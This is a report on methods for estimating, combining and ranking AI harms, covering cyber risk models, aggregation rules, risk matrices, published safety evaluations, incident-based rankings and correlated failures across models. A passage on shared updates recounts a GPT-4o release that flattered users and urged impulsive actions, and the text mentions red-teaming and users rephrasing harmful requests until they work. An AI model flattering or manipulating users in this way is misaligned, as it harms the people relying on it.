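SaferAI estimated annual damage at three levels of AI capability: a baseline with no useful AI, the best AI available in late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could do even the hardest tasks selected from both benchmarks. It reported the damage mainly as a multiple of the baseline. The estimates for late-2025 AI were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The estimates for the hypothetical AI were significantly higher still.

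In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the damage. One reason is that the AI estimators thought the tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is that the estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. In the vendor's example, reducing the highest plausible cost from $500,000 to $200,000 would lower the average from $140,000 to $90,000, with the same best guess. Part of the apparent reduction could therefore come from the estimators' confidence, and someone ranking the scenarios should not treat it as evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

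Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, although they think the models can help compare risks and set priorities. Their middle level is also out of date. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that during 2026 AI models became dramatically better at developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws.

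The simulation's range describes uncertainty about average annual damage, not how much damage varies from year to year, so it is also of limited use for assessing tail risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

### Narrow questions or one broad question

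A critic of SaferAI's method argued in an online discussion that it would be more accurate to show experts the AI model, tell them what it can do, and ask how much damage they expect. Experts could use everything they know about the model, including things that two benchmark scores leave out. They could also account for more criminals trying an attack if it becomes very profitable, and companies spending more on defence if losses mount. A fixed multiplication leaves out both effects, and either could greatly change the total.

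The researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to answer, and that older research on expert judgement supports breaking questions down. When the question is broad, two experts may give different totals because they imagined different attacks. Narrow questions make it clearer what the experts disagree about. Unlike a single total, the separate factors also help show where the risk comes from.

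The critic doubted that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree on every factor but would disagree about the total, they probably disagree about how the factors combine, and the organisers would hide that disagreement by choosing the formula. SaferAI's researchers conceded that they do not know whether narrow questions still help once the answers are multiplied together. They would like to use both approaches and check one against the other, but have lacked the time and money.

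Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, used both a model and direct estimates to study worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves and can destroy data on a large scale. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful exploits that worms need. Their model, which multiplied attackers' willingness, capability and potential damage, implied that expected damage from the first major worm attack would increase by about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Direct estimates of the overall risk from cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters implied that it would rise about three- to fivefold, with total expected damage from worms in the tens of billions of dollars.

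These results are compatible, but they are weak evidence that the two methods agree. The model covers only the first major attack, while the direct damage estimate covers every attack in a year. The respondents had also read an earlier version of the report, so its reasoning may have influenced their totals. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

Respondents in the worm study broadly agreed on the size of the total risk but disagreed substantially about some of the factors, such as states' willingness to launch worms. SaferAI's researchers, by contrast, had found it easier to get agreement on narrow questions.

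The vendor could choose its method by scenario. It has logs for ordinary leaks, so it can estimate each step separately. For a new kind of attack that would change how customers and criminals behave, a direct estimate is a useful check on the step-by-step one. If the two differ by a factor of ten, the vendor shouldn't rely on either until it knows why.

### Harms with no common unit

SaferAI measures all damage from cyberattacks in US dollars so that it can compare scenarios. Murray and colleagues chose this for simplicity and acknowledge that attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths. Some of that harm enters the estimates indirectly. When the experts discussed ransomware, one argument was that AI might help criminals extort more money by threatening hospital patients. This threat would raise the estimated ransom payment, but an injury to a patient would add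 to the total only through the costs that followed.

Even financial totals depend on what analysts choose to count. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates and counts stolen or extorted money, the cost of responding to incidents, and spending on defence, but excludes harms that are harder to measure. Defence spending is part of the burden of cybercrime on society, but including it can distort a ranking of mitigations. Buying better security would increase a company's measured damage, and an analyst who also subtracted the price of the security from its benefits would count that price twice.

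Comparing money with lives requires a more controversial choice, the dollar value of a life. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain biological capabilities. That is an increase of 1,200 expected deaths a year. At $1m per life, this equals $1.2 billion, near the bottom of Halstead and Righetti's range for worms, but at $10m per life it equals $12 billion, above the top of the range. The value chosen for a life could therefore determine which of these two hypothetical risks someone reduces first.

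Severity scales have the same problem, although they can make it less visible. Saeri and colleagues' thresholds for catastrophe included a million deaths and $100 billion in losses. Treating those as equally bad implies a value of about $100,000 per death.

Converting every harm into money can also hide who suffers it. The $80,000 for a leak in the invented case might cover the customer's investigation and legal fees but leave out the distress of the people whose data became public. Those people did not choose the assistant and may never receive compensation.

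The vendor may be able to rank the scenarios without putting an exact price on that distress. The harm from scenario B would equal that from scenario A if each leak cost $100,000, so leaks would rank first if the omitted harm is worth more than $20,000 per leak, or $100 per person if a typical leak exposes 200 people. People who would never agree on the value of privacy might still agree that it is more than $100.

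## Rules for combining scenarios into a score or ranking

Even with an estimate for each scenario, the vendor's ranking depends on the aggregation rule. Expected harm is one option, and other rules put a different scenario first with the same estimates.

### Six rules and one invented table

In the invented case, an average year brings the vendor's 1,000 customers 50 cases of wrong advice at $20,000 each (A), ten data leaks at $80,000 (B) and ten faulty deletions at $60,000 (C). Six common rules give these scores, with two settings for the geometric mean and for CVaR:

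| Rule | A: wrong advice | B: data leak | C: faulty deletion | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean over customers | $1,000 | $800 | $600 | A, B, C |
| Weighted sum, deletions count double | $1,000 | $800 | $1,200 | C, A, B |
| Worst case | $20,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | B, C, A |
| Geometric mean of chance and cost, equal weights | 10.0 | 8.9 | 7.7 | A, B, C |
| Geometric mean, 60% of the weight on cost | 11.5 | 13.9 | 11.7 | B, C, A |
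| CVaR, worst-hit 1% of customers | $20,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | B, C, A |
| CVaR, worst-hit 5% of customers | $20,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | A, B, C |
| Likelihood-by-severity matrix | 2 | 3 | 3 | B and C tied, then A |

Leaks (B) and deletions (C) are equally likely, but a leak causes a larger loss, so B never ranks below C unless the vendor gives deletions extra weight. The rules differ mostly in where they place A, because some rank a frequent, smaller loss above a rare, larger one and others do the opposite.

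The *simple mean* adds up the harm to every customer and divides by the number of customers:

Mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

In the table, this is the expected harm per customer. Using it implies the value judgement that a dollar of harm counts the same whoever loses it. That suits a vendor that compensates every customer, because the mean times 1,000 is its average yearly bill. It is harder to defend if an $80,000 loss would bankrupt a small customer and a $20,000 loss would not.

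A *weighted sum* multiplies each result by a weight before adding:

Weighted sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In the table, the vendor gives deletions a weight of 2 because some files can never be recovered. Any weight above 1.67 would put C first, so the vendor would need to defend roughly that number, not just the idea that deletions are worse than the estimates suggest. Weights are useful when the estimates leave out something that people can roughly value, such as the distress of people whose data leaked. Setting every weight to 1 is also a judgement, because it gives zero value to whatever the estimates omit.

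The *worst case* is the largest single result:

Worst case = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The worst-case rule ignores frequency, so B would still rank first if a leak happened to only one customer in a century. The rule is useful for checking whether any harm exceeds what a customer could survive, but it is a poor guide to spending because making leaks rarer wouldn't lower B's score.

*CVaR* is a compromise between the mean and the worst case:

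CVaR = average harm in the worst share *s* of results

The choice of *s* is a value judgement. When *s* is 1%, the score for B is the average harm to the ten customers who suffered a leak. When *s* is 5%, the score averages the same ten losses over 50 customers and falls to $16,000. The order of A and B changes at exactly 4%, so a vendor that picked 5% because it is conventional would have set its top priority unintentionally. CVaR suits a vendor that cares most about its worst-hit customers. The vendor could also apply CVaR to its own total losses in a bad year, but it would then need to know how many customers are harmed together.

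A *geometric mean* multiplies the results and takes a root:

Geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

It can combine quantities in different units, such as a chance and a cost, because switching from dollars to euros changes every score by the same factor. With a weight *w* on cost, the formula becomes:

Score = chance^(1−w) × cost^w

The scores in the table use percentages and thousands of dollars. With equal weights, the score is the square root of chance times cost, so the order is the same as for expected harm. If the weight on cost rises from 50% to 60%, A falls from first to last. The rule suits cases where people care more about proportional increases in one quantity than in the other. Its serious weakness is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. If the vendor's tests produced no faulty deletions, C would get the lowest possible score, however costly a deletion might be.

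### Likelihood-by-severity matrices

A risk matrix turns a likelihood band and a severity band into one rating, as the table in Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook does. The invented vendor's matrix has nine cells:

| Rating | Likelihood per customer per year | Severity per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 2% | Below $25,000 |
| 2 | 2% to 10% | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| 3 | Above 10% | Above $50,000 |

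The vendor multiplies the two ratings. A gets 2 × 1 = 2, while B and C each get 1 × 3 = 3. The matrix therefore ranks B and C above A, even though A has the largest expected harm, 67% higher than C's.

The bands cause this reversal by shrinking A's advantage in likelihood more than B's advantage in severity. A is five times as likely as B, but its likelihood rating is only twice as high. B costs four times as much as A, and its severity rating is three times as high. If the vendor had set the first severity boundary at $15,000 instead of $25,000, A would have scored 4 and come first.

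*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that matrices in general have this problem. They can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because placing an uncertain consequence in one severity band takes judgement.

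A matrix can be worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the likelier risks on a list tend to be less severe, as in the invented case. This is different from correlation between harms.

For example, suppose an analyst expresses severity as a percentage of the worst possible loss, and each risk's chance and severity add up to 80%. In the analyst's matrix, a risk is "low" if both values are below 50% and "medium" if one is above 50%.

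- A risk with a 40% chance and 40% severity gets "low". Its expected harm is 16% of the worst possible loss.
- A risk with a 70% chance and 10% severity gets "medium". Its expected harm is 7%.

Every "low" risk on this list has an expected harm between 15% and 16%, and every "medium" risk is below 15%. So whenever two risks have different ratings, the matrix ranks the one with lower expected harm first, while random ordering would get half of those pairs right on average.

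The conditions that produce this extreme example may not be unusual. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through Cox's proof, explains that the basic result about ranking errors assumes likelihood and severity are independent and evenly spread. Errors are more common when the two are negatively correlated. Cox, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, warns that negative correlation may be common in practice because lists often mix rare, severe events with frequent, minor ones. A list of AI hazards that ranges from wrong answers to biological weapons could easily fit that description.

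Adding more factors doesn't solve the problem. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, compares two biological agents, each scored from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. The first scores 3, 3 and 6, and the second scores 4, 4 and 4. If 3 and 4 count as "medium" and 5 and 6 as "high", the first agent looks worse because it has two mediums and a high, while the second has three mediums. But both sets of scores add up to 12, and if the factors multiply, the second agent is worse, at 64 against 54 (the article misprints the 54 as 36).

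Rozell recommends a simple model that uses only the most important numbers and doesn't put them into bands. When there isn't time for that, Rozell prefers informal expert judgement to a matrix, which can make a subjective ranking look objective.

Matrices can still be useful in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's concern on a public health example involving tainted blood. They note that a matrix can promote discussion and help to distinguish high risks from low ones. If one risk is both more likely and more severe than another, a sensibly designed matrix will never rate it lower, although it may rate the two the same. Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity are positively correlated.

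The vendor could use a matrix in a first meeting to decide which scenarios deserve a proper estimate. Once it has the estimates, it has no good reason to convert them back into the matrix's bands. Even a correctly ordered list may not lead to the best choice of mitigations. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, finds that working down a priority list can conflict with choosing the best set when the risk reductions are correlated.

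### How published evaluations combine their results

Most published scores rank models, although some also break the results down by hazard.

**AILuminate.** The scoring rule behind MLCommons' grades is a simple mean of passes and failures, as Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain:

Score = violating responses / all responses × 100%

The overall grade pools the responses from all 12 hazard categories. Each hazard grade uses only the responses to that category's prompts. A model earns "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its responses are violating. The other four grades depend on how its score compares with the reference system's.

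Pooling gives a violating response about defamation the same weight as one about weapons, and gives categories with more prompts more influence. This may be acceptable for a buyer who wants one grade for a yes-or-no decision.

The hazard grades are hard to compare because each hazard has its own reference score. Suppose the reference system gives violating responses to 1% of weapons prompts and 10% of prompts asking for specialised advice. A model with violation rates of 4% and 12% would get "Poor" for weapons and "Good" for advice, although it fails three times as often on advice.

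AILuminate also counts each violating response only under the prompt's category. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a response endorsing violent crime against people of a certain race could belong under both hate and violent crimes. Readers can't tell from the published grades how often two hazards appear in the same response, though they might be able to tell from the responses themselves. The automated evaluator also makes mistakes, and its margin of error can span more than one grade.

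*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes **measurement trees**, which show every step of an aggregation. Individual results are at the bottom of the tree. Each node above them summarises the results below it using a stated rule, which can differ between levels.

They illustrate this with four results: 1, 3, 2 and 2. If a tree pairs the first two results and the last two, and takes the mean at each level, the final score is 2. If it takes the maximum instead, the score is 3. Grouping can also change the mean. If the 1 is in its own group and the other three results share another, the mean of the group means is 1.67, while the maximum is still 3. An organisation that averages hazard categories can therefore change its overall score by splitting one category into two.

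NIST used such trees for its Contextual Robustness Index in ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of three AI applications, one for planning travel, one for planning meals, and one for discussing television shows without spoilers. The index runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The top-level score is the maximum of three results: one from fixed test prompts, one from red teamers trying to break the application's rules, and one from people using it normally. Lower levels of the tree use means and medians.

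NIST (2025) reports that the meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 with red teamers and 2.80 in normal use. Its overall score was the highest of these, 6.30, whereas the mean would have been 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores behind the 6.30 came from small samples. Using the maximum is cautious, but here it based the overall score on the weakest evidence.

Taking the maximum at the top of the tree also doesn't guarantee that the overall score reflects the worst result. The travel planner scored 7.41 for superfluous information in normal use but only 2.88 overall, because the means and medians lower in the tree had already diluted the 7.41.

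NIST warns against comparing the three applications' scores because the applications did different tasks. The index also doesn't rank hazards by harm, since it includes items such as unhelpful answers and unnatural dialogue with no estimate of the damage they do. It is more useful for finding one application's weak points.

In principle, someone can rank two trees with the same structure and rules if one scores at least as high as the other at every point. Many pairs will fail this test. In the invented case, a leak would rank above a deletion because it is equally likely and costs more. Wrong advice could not be ranked against either, because it is more likely but costs less. An incomplete ranking is less convenient than a full one, but it shows which comparisons depend on the choice of rule.

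In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess, using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. They changed each item's request in four ways, such as rewording it, and also placed it in a simulated workplace or similar setting. Higher scores mean safer behavior.

Users can switch between two rules. One averages the results across all conditions. The other takes each item's lowest score across the conditions, then averages those scores over the items. The second rule lowered every model's score, by 14 to 37 points.

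The worst-case score also separated models with nearly identical averages. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all averaged between 72.3 and 72.4, but their worst-case scores were 35.8, 50.3 and 49.3, respectively. A buyer worried about users who rephrase a harmful request until it works would have good reason to avoid Llama 3.1 8B, but couldn't tell this from the averages.

Less obviously, the average gives the simulated setting as much weight as the four changes to the request combined. If all five conditions counted equally, Gemma and Qwen would score about 76 and 77, while Llama would stay at about 72.5, so the apparent tie came partly from the weights.

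The "worst case" here is less strict than the maximum in the invented table because the dashboard still averages over items, so one disastrous response among 1,188 items would barely change it. Some of the drop may also come from changes to the questions. When a human checked a sample of the changed items, 83% still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did.

The dashboard also lets users adjust how much a model's general capability counts against it:

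Score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

This is a weighted geometric mean, where *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score and *w* is the weight on capability. The result depends only on the model's behaviour at *w* = 0 and only on its capability at *w* = 1. Suppose one model has a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 60, and another has 60 and 20. The first ranks as safer until *w* reaches about 0.36, after which the second does. It makes sense to count capability because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, but test results can't determine what *w* should be.

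The dashboard ranks models and the companies that provide them, not hazards. In its main overview, Anthropic's models score 85.7 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and 59.8 on harmful manipulation, but these scores leave out severity. Readers may not notice this omission. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. How far such composite scores can be trusted also depends on how stable they are when the inputs and weights change.

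**SHARP.** Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges assess each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which includes false or overconfident claims. The researchers turn the assessments into four scores *h* between 0 and 1 and combine them:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

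If one score is 0.5 and the rest are zero, H is 0.5, and if two are 0.5 and the rest are zero, H is 0.75. The formula gives the chance of at least one of four independent events, but the researchers use it only as a convenient way to combine the scores. They don't claim the four kinds of harm are independent.

Many of the worst responses have an H close to 1, which makes them hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore convert H to a "log-risk", L = −log(1 − H). The conversion is also a value judgement, because a rise in H from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much log-risk as a rise from 0 to 0.9. The main result for each model is its CVaR, the average log-risk for the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 responses).

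Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean log-risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50), so a buyer comparing the two would pick Claude by the mean and Gemini by CVaR. They were the only two of the 11 models whose order differed between the two rankings. Abhishek and colleagues caution that models with similar CVaRs can be statistically indistinguishable, and they recommend sorting models into tiers instead of relying on exact ranks.

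The choice of rule seems to matter more for ranking the harms within one model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, epistemic unreliability had the highest mean score of the four dimensions. But in the worst 5% of prompts, it contributed the smallest share of the log-risk, 18%, while bias contributed the largest, 35%. A developer would therefore start with epistemic unreliability if they used the means, but with bias if they used the worst 5%. The logarithm may explain part of this reversal, since it gives extra weight to the highest scores. The scores come from AI judges and don't measure real-world damage.

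### Rankings from incident reports

Two studies rank kinds of harm directly, using records of past AI incidents. Both try to avoid quantifying severity, and they describe their scores as measures of how concentrated harm is. Their results show that a concentration score can be a poor guide to which harms to mitigate first.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, used 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The annotations record the kind of harm and the group that suffered it. The researchers put nine groups in order of severity, from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9. For each kind of harm, they plotted the cumulative share of records against the severity rank and took the area under the curve. The result, called AIH, simplifies to:

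AIH = (average severity rank − 0.5) / number of ranks

AIH gives the same order as the average rank, although the researchers present it as a measure of concentration. It also treats the steps between ranks as equal, which they hoped to avoid by using ranks.

Political and economic harms came first, with an AIH of 0.85. Physical and psychological harms followed at 0.73, and financial and business harms came last at 0.51. With nine groups, an AIH of 0.85 corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2, and 0.51 to about 5.1.

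These ranks describe who was harmed, not how badly. Workers are at rank 5, so the death of a worker would count for less than a misleading political advert that affected the general public. The calculation also uses only the shares within each kind of harm, not the number of incidents, so a kind of harm with three records could outrank one with 300.

Vei and colleagues stress that their order of groups is only an illustration, and they tested how changing it affects the ranking. Swapping up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups barely affected the ranking, so it can tolerate small disagreements about which groups matter most. Large disagreements could change it substantially, because across all possible orders the scores for physical harms and for political and economic harms each ranged from 0.13 to 0.86.

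*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The researchers wanted a measure that uses all three ratings together.

They started from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unevenly a population shares its income. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. For each kind of harm, the researchers counted the incidents at each severity level from 1 to 5, then measured how unevenly the counts were spread across the levels. One of their two main indices is:

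R = (sum of the distances between all pairs of levels) / (2 × d × n²)

Here *n* is the number of levels (five) and *d* is the number of ratings (three). The distance between two levels depends on the difference between their incident counts, each divided by the average count for that rating. If every level has the same number of incidents, R is zero. If all the incidents are at one level, R is about 0.462, whether that level is 1 or 5.

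Environmental harm ranked first, with an R of 0.461, almost exactly the value for incidents that are all at one level. The AIH scores the researchers calculated from the same data show that this level was 1, the lowest positive rating. Environmental harm therefore ranked first because nearly all the incidents had the same very low rating for it. Malicious content, which had the highest AIH for direct harm, ranked last. The researchers' other main index ranked all ten kinds of harm in exactly the reverse order of AIH for direct harm.

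Giudici and colleagues say that a high concentration score doesn't by itself mean a harm is more severe or more common, and that it should be used alongside other evidence. They still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when setting mitigation priorities. The numbers give little support for this, because a company that followed the concentration ranking would start with the harms rated least severe.

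Incident reports have limits that better formulas wouldn't fix. A harm enters a repository only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and reports it, so a false story that spreads widely is more likely to appear than a data leak that few people notice. The reports don't show how often people used a system without harm, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. They also can't include catastrophes that haven't happened. Vei and colleagues cite evidence that editors of the AI Incident Database often disagree about how severe an incident was.

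Incident reports have an advantage over most test results because they can record several harms from the same event. The MIT tracker rates every incident on all ten kinds of harm, so its data could show which kinds tend to occur together. The rankings don't include that information, because each kind of harm gets a separate score.

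## Which AI harms occur together, and how this is measured

An analyst can find out which harms occur together by looking for shared causes or shared failures. Shared causes are easier to document. Harms can become correlated when AI systems are copies of the same model, share an update, supplier or component, react to the same outside event, or were trained in similar ways at different companies. They can also become correlated when the same people are exposed to many systems.

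### One cause, many deployments

Driverless cars are a good example of identical copies because every car in a fleet runs the same software. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled the cars after at least 13 instances of vehicles driving into highway construction zones. Every recalled car had the fault, according to the US road safety regulator, cited in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). But the fault could cause harm only when a car reached a closed lane, so it could affect one car at a time even though all of them shared it, and there was about one known incident for every 300 cars.

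Copies of the same system can also fail together. In Wuhan, China, more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped one evening in the spring of 2026, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. The fault might have been in the driving software or in a server the cars depend on, and each would need a different repair.

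An update to a shared model can expose every user to a new flaw within a day or so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened an existing signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

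An update can also cause harm without changing the model. In July 2025, a change to the code behind the Grok chatbot on X restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The change was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A safety test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem.

Deployments that run different models can fail together if they share a supplier. In August 2025, hackers used stolen login tokens from Salesloft Drift, an AI chat agent for sales, to take data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which provides customer-management software. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, said the campaign ran from at least August 8 to August 18, and one of its analysts told CyberScoop that the group knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.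 The thefts did not depend on the chat agent's answers, so testing those answers would not have predicted them.

LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to connect their software to AI models, has about 23 million downloads a week. On October 21, 2026, attackers published a version with malware that steals passwords and access keys. It stayed on the main public repository for Python software for less than two hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that users downloaded it about 49,000 times and that the attackers were testing stolen credentials within hours. LiteLLM's developers traced the attack to a key they had accidentally published in May and never revoked. One organisation can download a package many times, so there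 were probably far fewer victims than downloads.

An event that affects many AI deployments at once can cause problems even if each deployment would handle it well alone. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but as a precaution they sometimes ask a remote team for confirmation first. Waymo found that this had worked well in smaller outages, but this time so many cars asked at once that the team fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo halted its service and resumed a day later.

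The hypothetical vendor could have the same problem if its staff had to approve every large deletion. A team that can check 50 requests an hour would look reliable in a test with one customer, but it would fall behind if an event led 500 customers to each send one in the same hour.

### Similar training at different companies

Buying models from different companies may not protect against shared failures. The largest test of this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), studied more than 350 models, mostly using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It left out correct answers because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

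| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong answers and most of Hugging Face's have nine. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than the random rate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

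More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, a regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, rising to about 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about five points, while sharing a company or a base architecture adds seven or eight. So a buyer who chooses the best model from each of two companies may get models whose errors overlap more than the buyer expects.

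The random rates in the table hold only if all wrong answers are equally tempting, which is often false. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and 80% of the models that get it wrong choose the first, 10% the second and 10% the third. Two models that make their mistakes independently would then agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time when both are wrong. That is more than the average on HELM, so misleading questions could explain much of the agreement there.

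Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They tested 38 models, which make 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks, and sampled five answers per question from each model. They considered only the comparisons in which at least one model in a pair was wrong, and counted the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then calculated the share to expect by chance:

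Expected share = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors are independent. The last term, *h*, is the chance that two wrong answers match. The researchers estimated it for each question from the other 36 models, so it is high when a question has one very tempting wrong answer. The corrected score is:

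κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

A κ of 0 means that two models share no more errors than expected, and the maximum is 1. For example, if two models are each wrong 20% of the time and *h* is 50%, the expected share is 0.04 / 0.36 × 0.5, or about 5.6%. If they give the same wrong answer in 20% of the comparisons, κ is (0.20 − 0.056) / (1 − 0.056), or about 0.15.

The average κ in the study was about 0.14, both for pairs whose ordinary answers were most similar in meaning and for pairs whose answers were least similar. This is much less striking than 60% agreement, but it is still above chance.

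Whether to correct for tempting wrong answers depends on the purpose. The correction helps identify pairs of models that are unusually alike, which is useful when choosing two models to check each other's work. But it can understate how many customers will receive the same bad advice. If a question leads every model to the same wrong answer, customers will get that answer whichever model they use, and the correction removes part of that agreement.

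Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs share errors. They compressed pairs of answers to 100 open-ended prompts, separately and then together. If two answers take up little more space together than one does alone, they have many patterns in common. After adjustment for how often each character appeared, κ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The direction was the same on all ten benchmarks after they controlled for capability and similarity of meaning, but the relationship was modest (rank correlation about −0.22). Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected.

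The evidence covers only pairs of models, which seriously limits what can be concluded about large groups. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of requests, and any two of them fail together on 4%. These results are consistent with all three failing together on anywhere from 0% to 4% of requests.

Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because both errors depend on the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing in common except not knowing the answers. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to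 0.3, which suggests that the models are unusually alike. Error correlations for individual people on the same 568 questions would be a better comparison.

Similar training data may cause different models to fail on the same cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically when models trained on one dataset will all fail on the same case, and separates errors caused by the data from errors caused by randomness in training. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the population. A dataset of 1,000 randomly chosen records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group, compared with 0.7% for a dataset of 5,000. If the group is missing, every model trained on the dataset may make the same mistake about its members, and retraining with a different random seed won't help because the data lacks the necessary information.

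If the errors come from randomness in training instead, using several separately trained models can reduce the chance that all of them fail. If each of three models has an independent 10% chance of failing on a case, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues' theory concerns programs that sort cases into two categories, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy, but it shows why an analyst should ask what two models have in common before treating them as independent.

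### The same people, many systems

When many organisations use similar models, the same person can lose out repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 language models that scored 60 résumés against job descriptions. They assumed every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got no interview. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview.

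Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, and good recruiters would have rejected them too, so the figure is not an error rate. The study is also a simulation and uses no records of real people rejected by companies.

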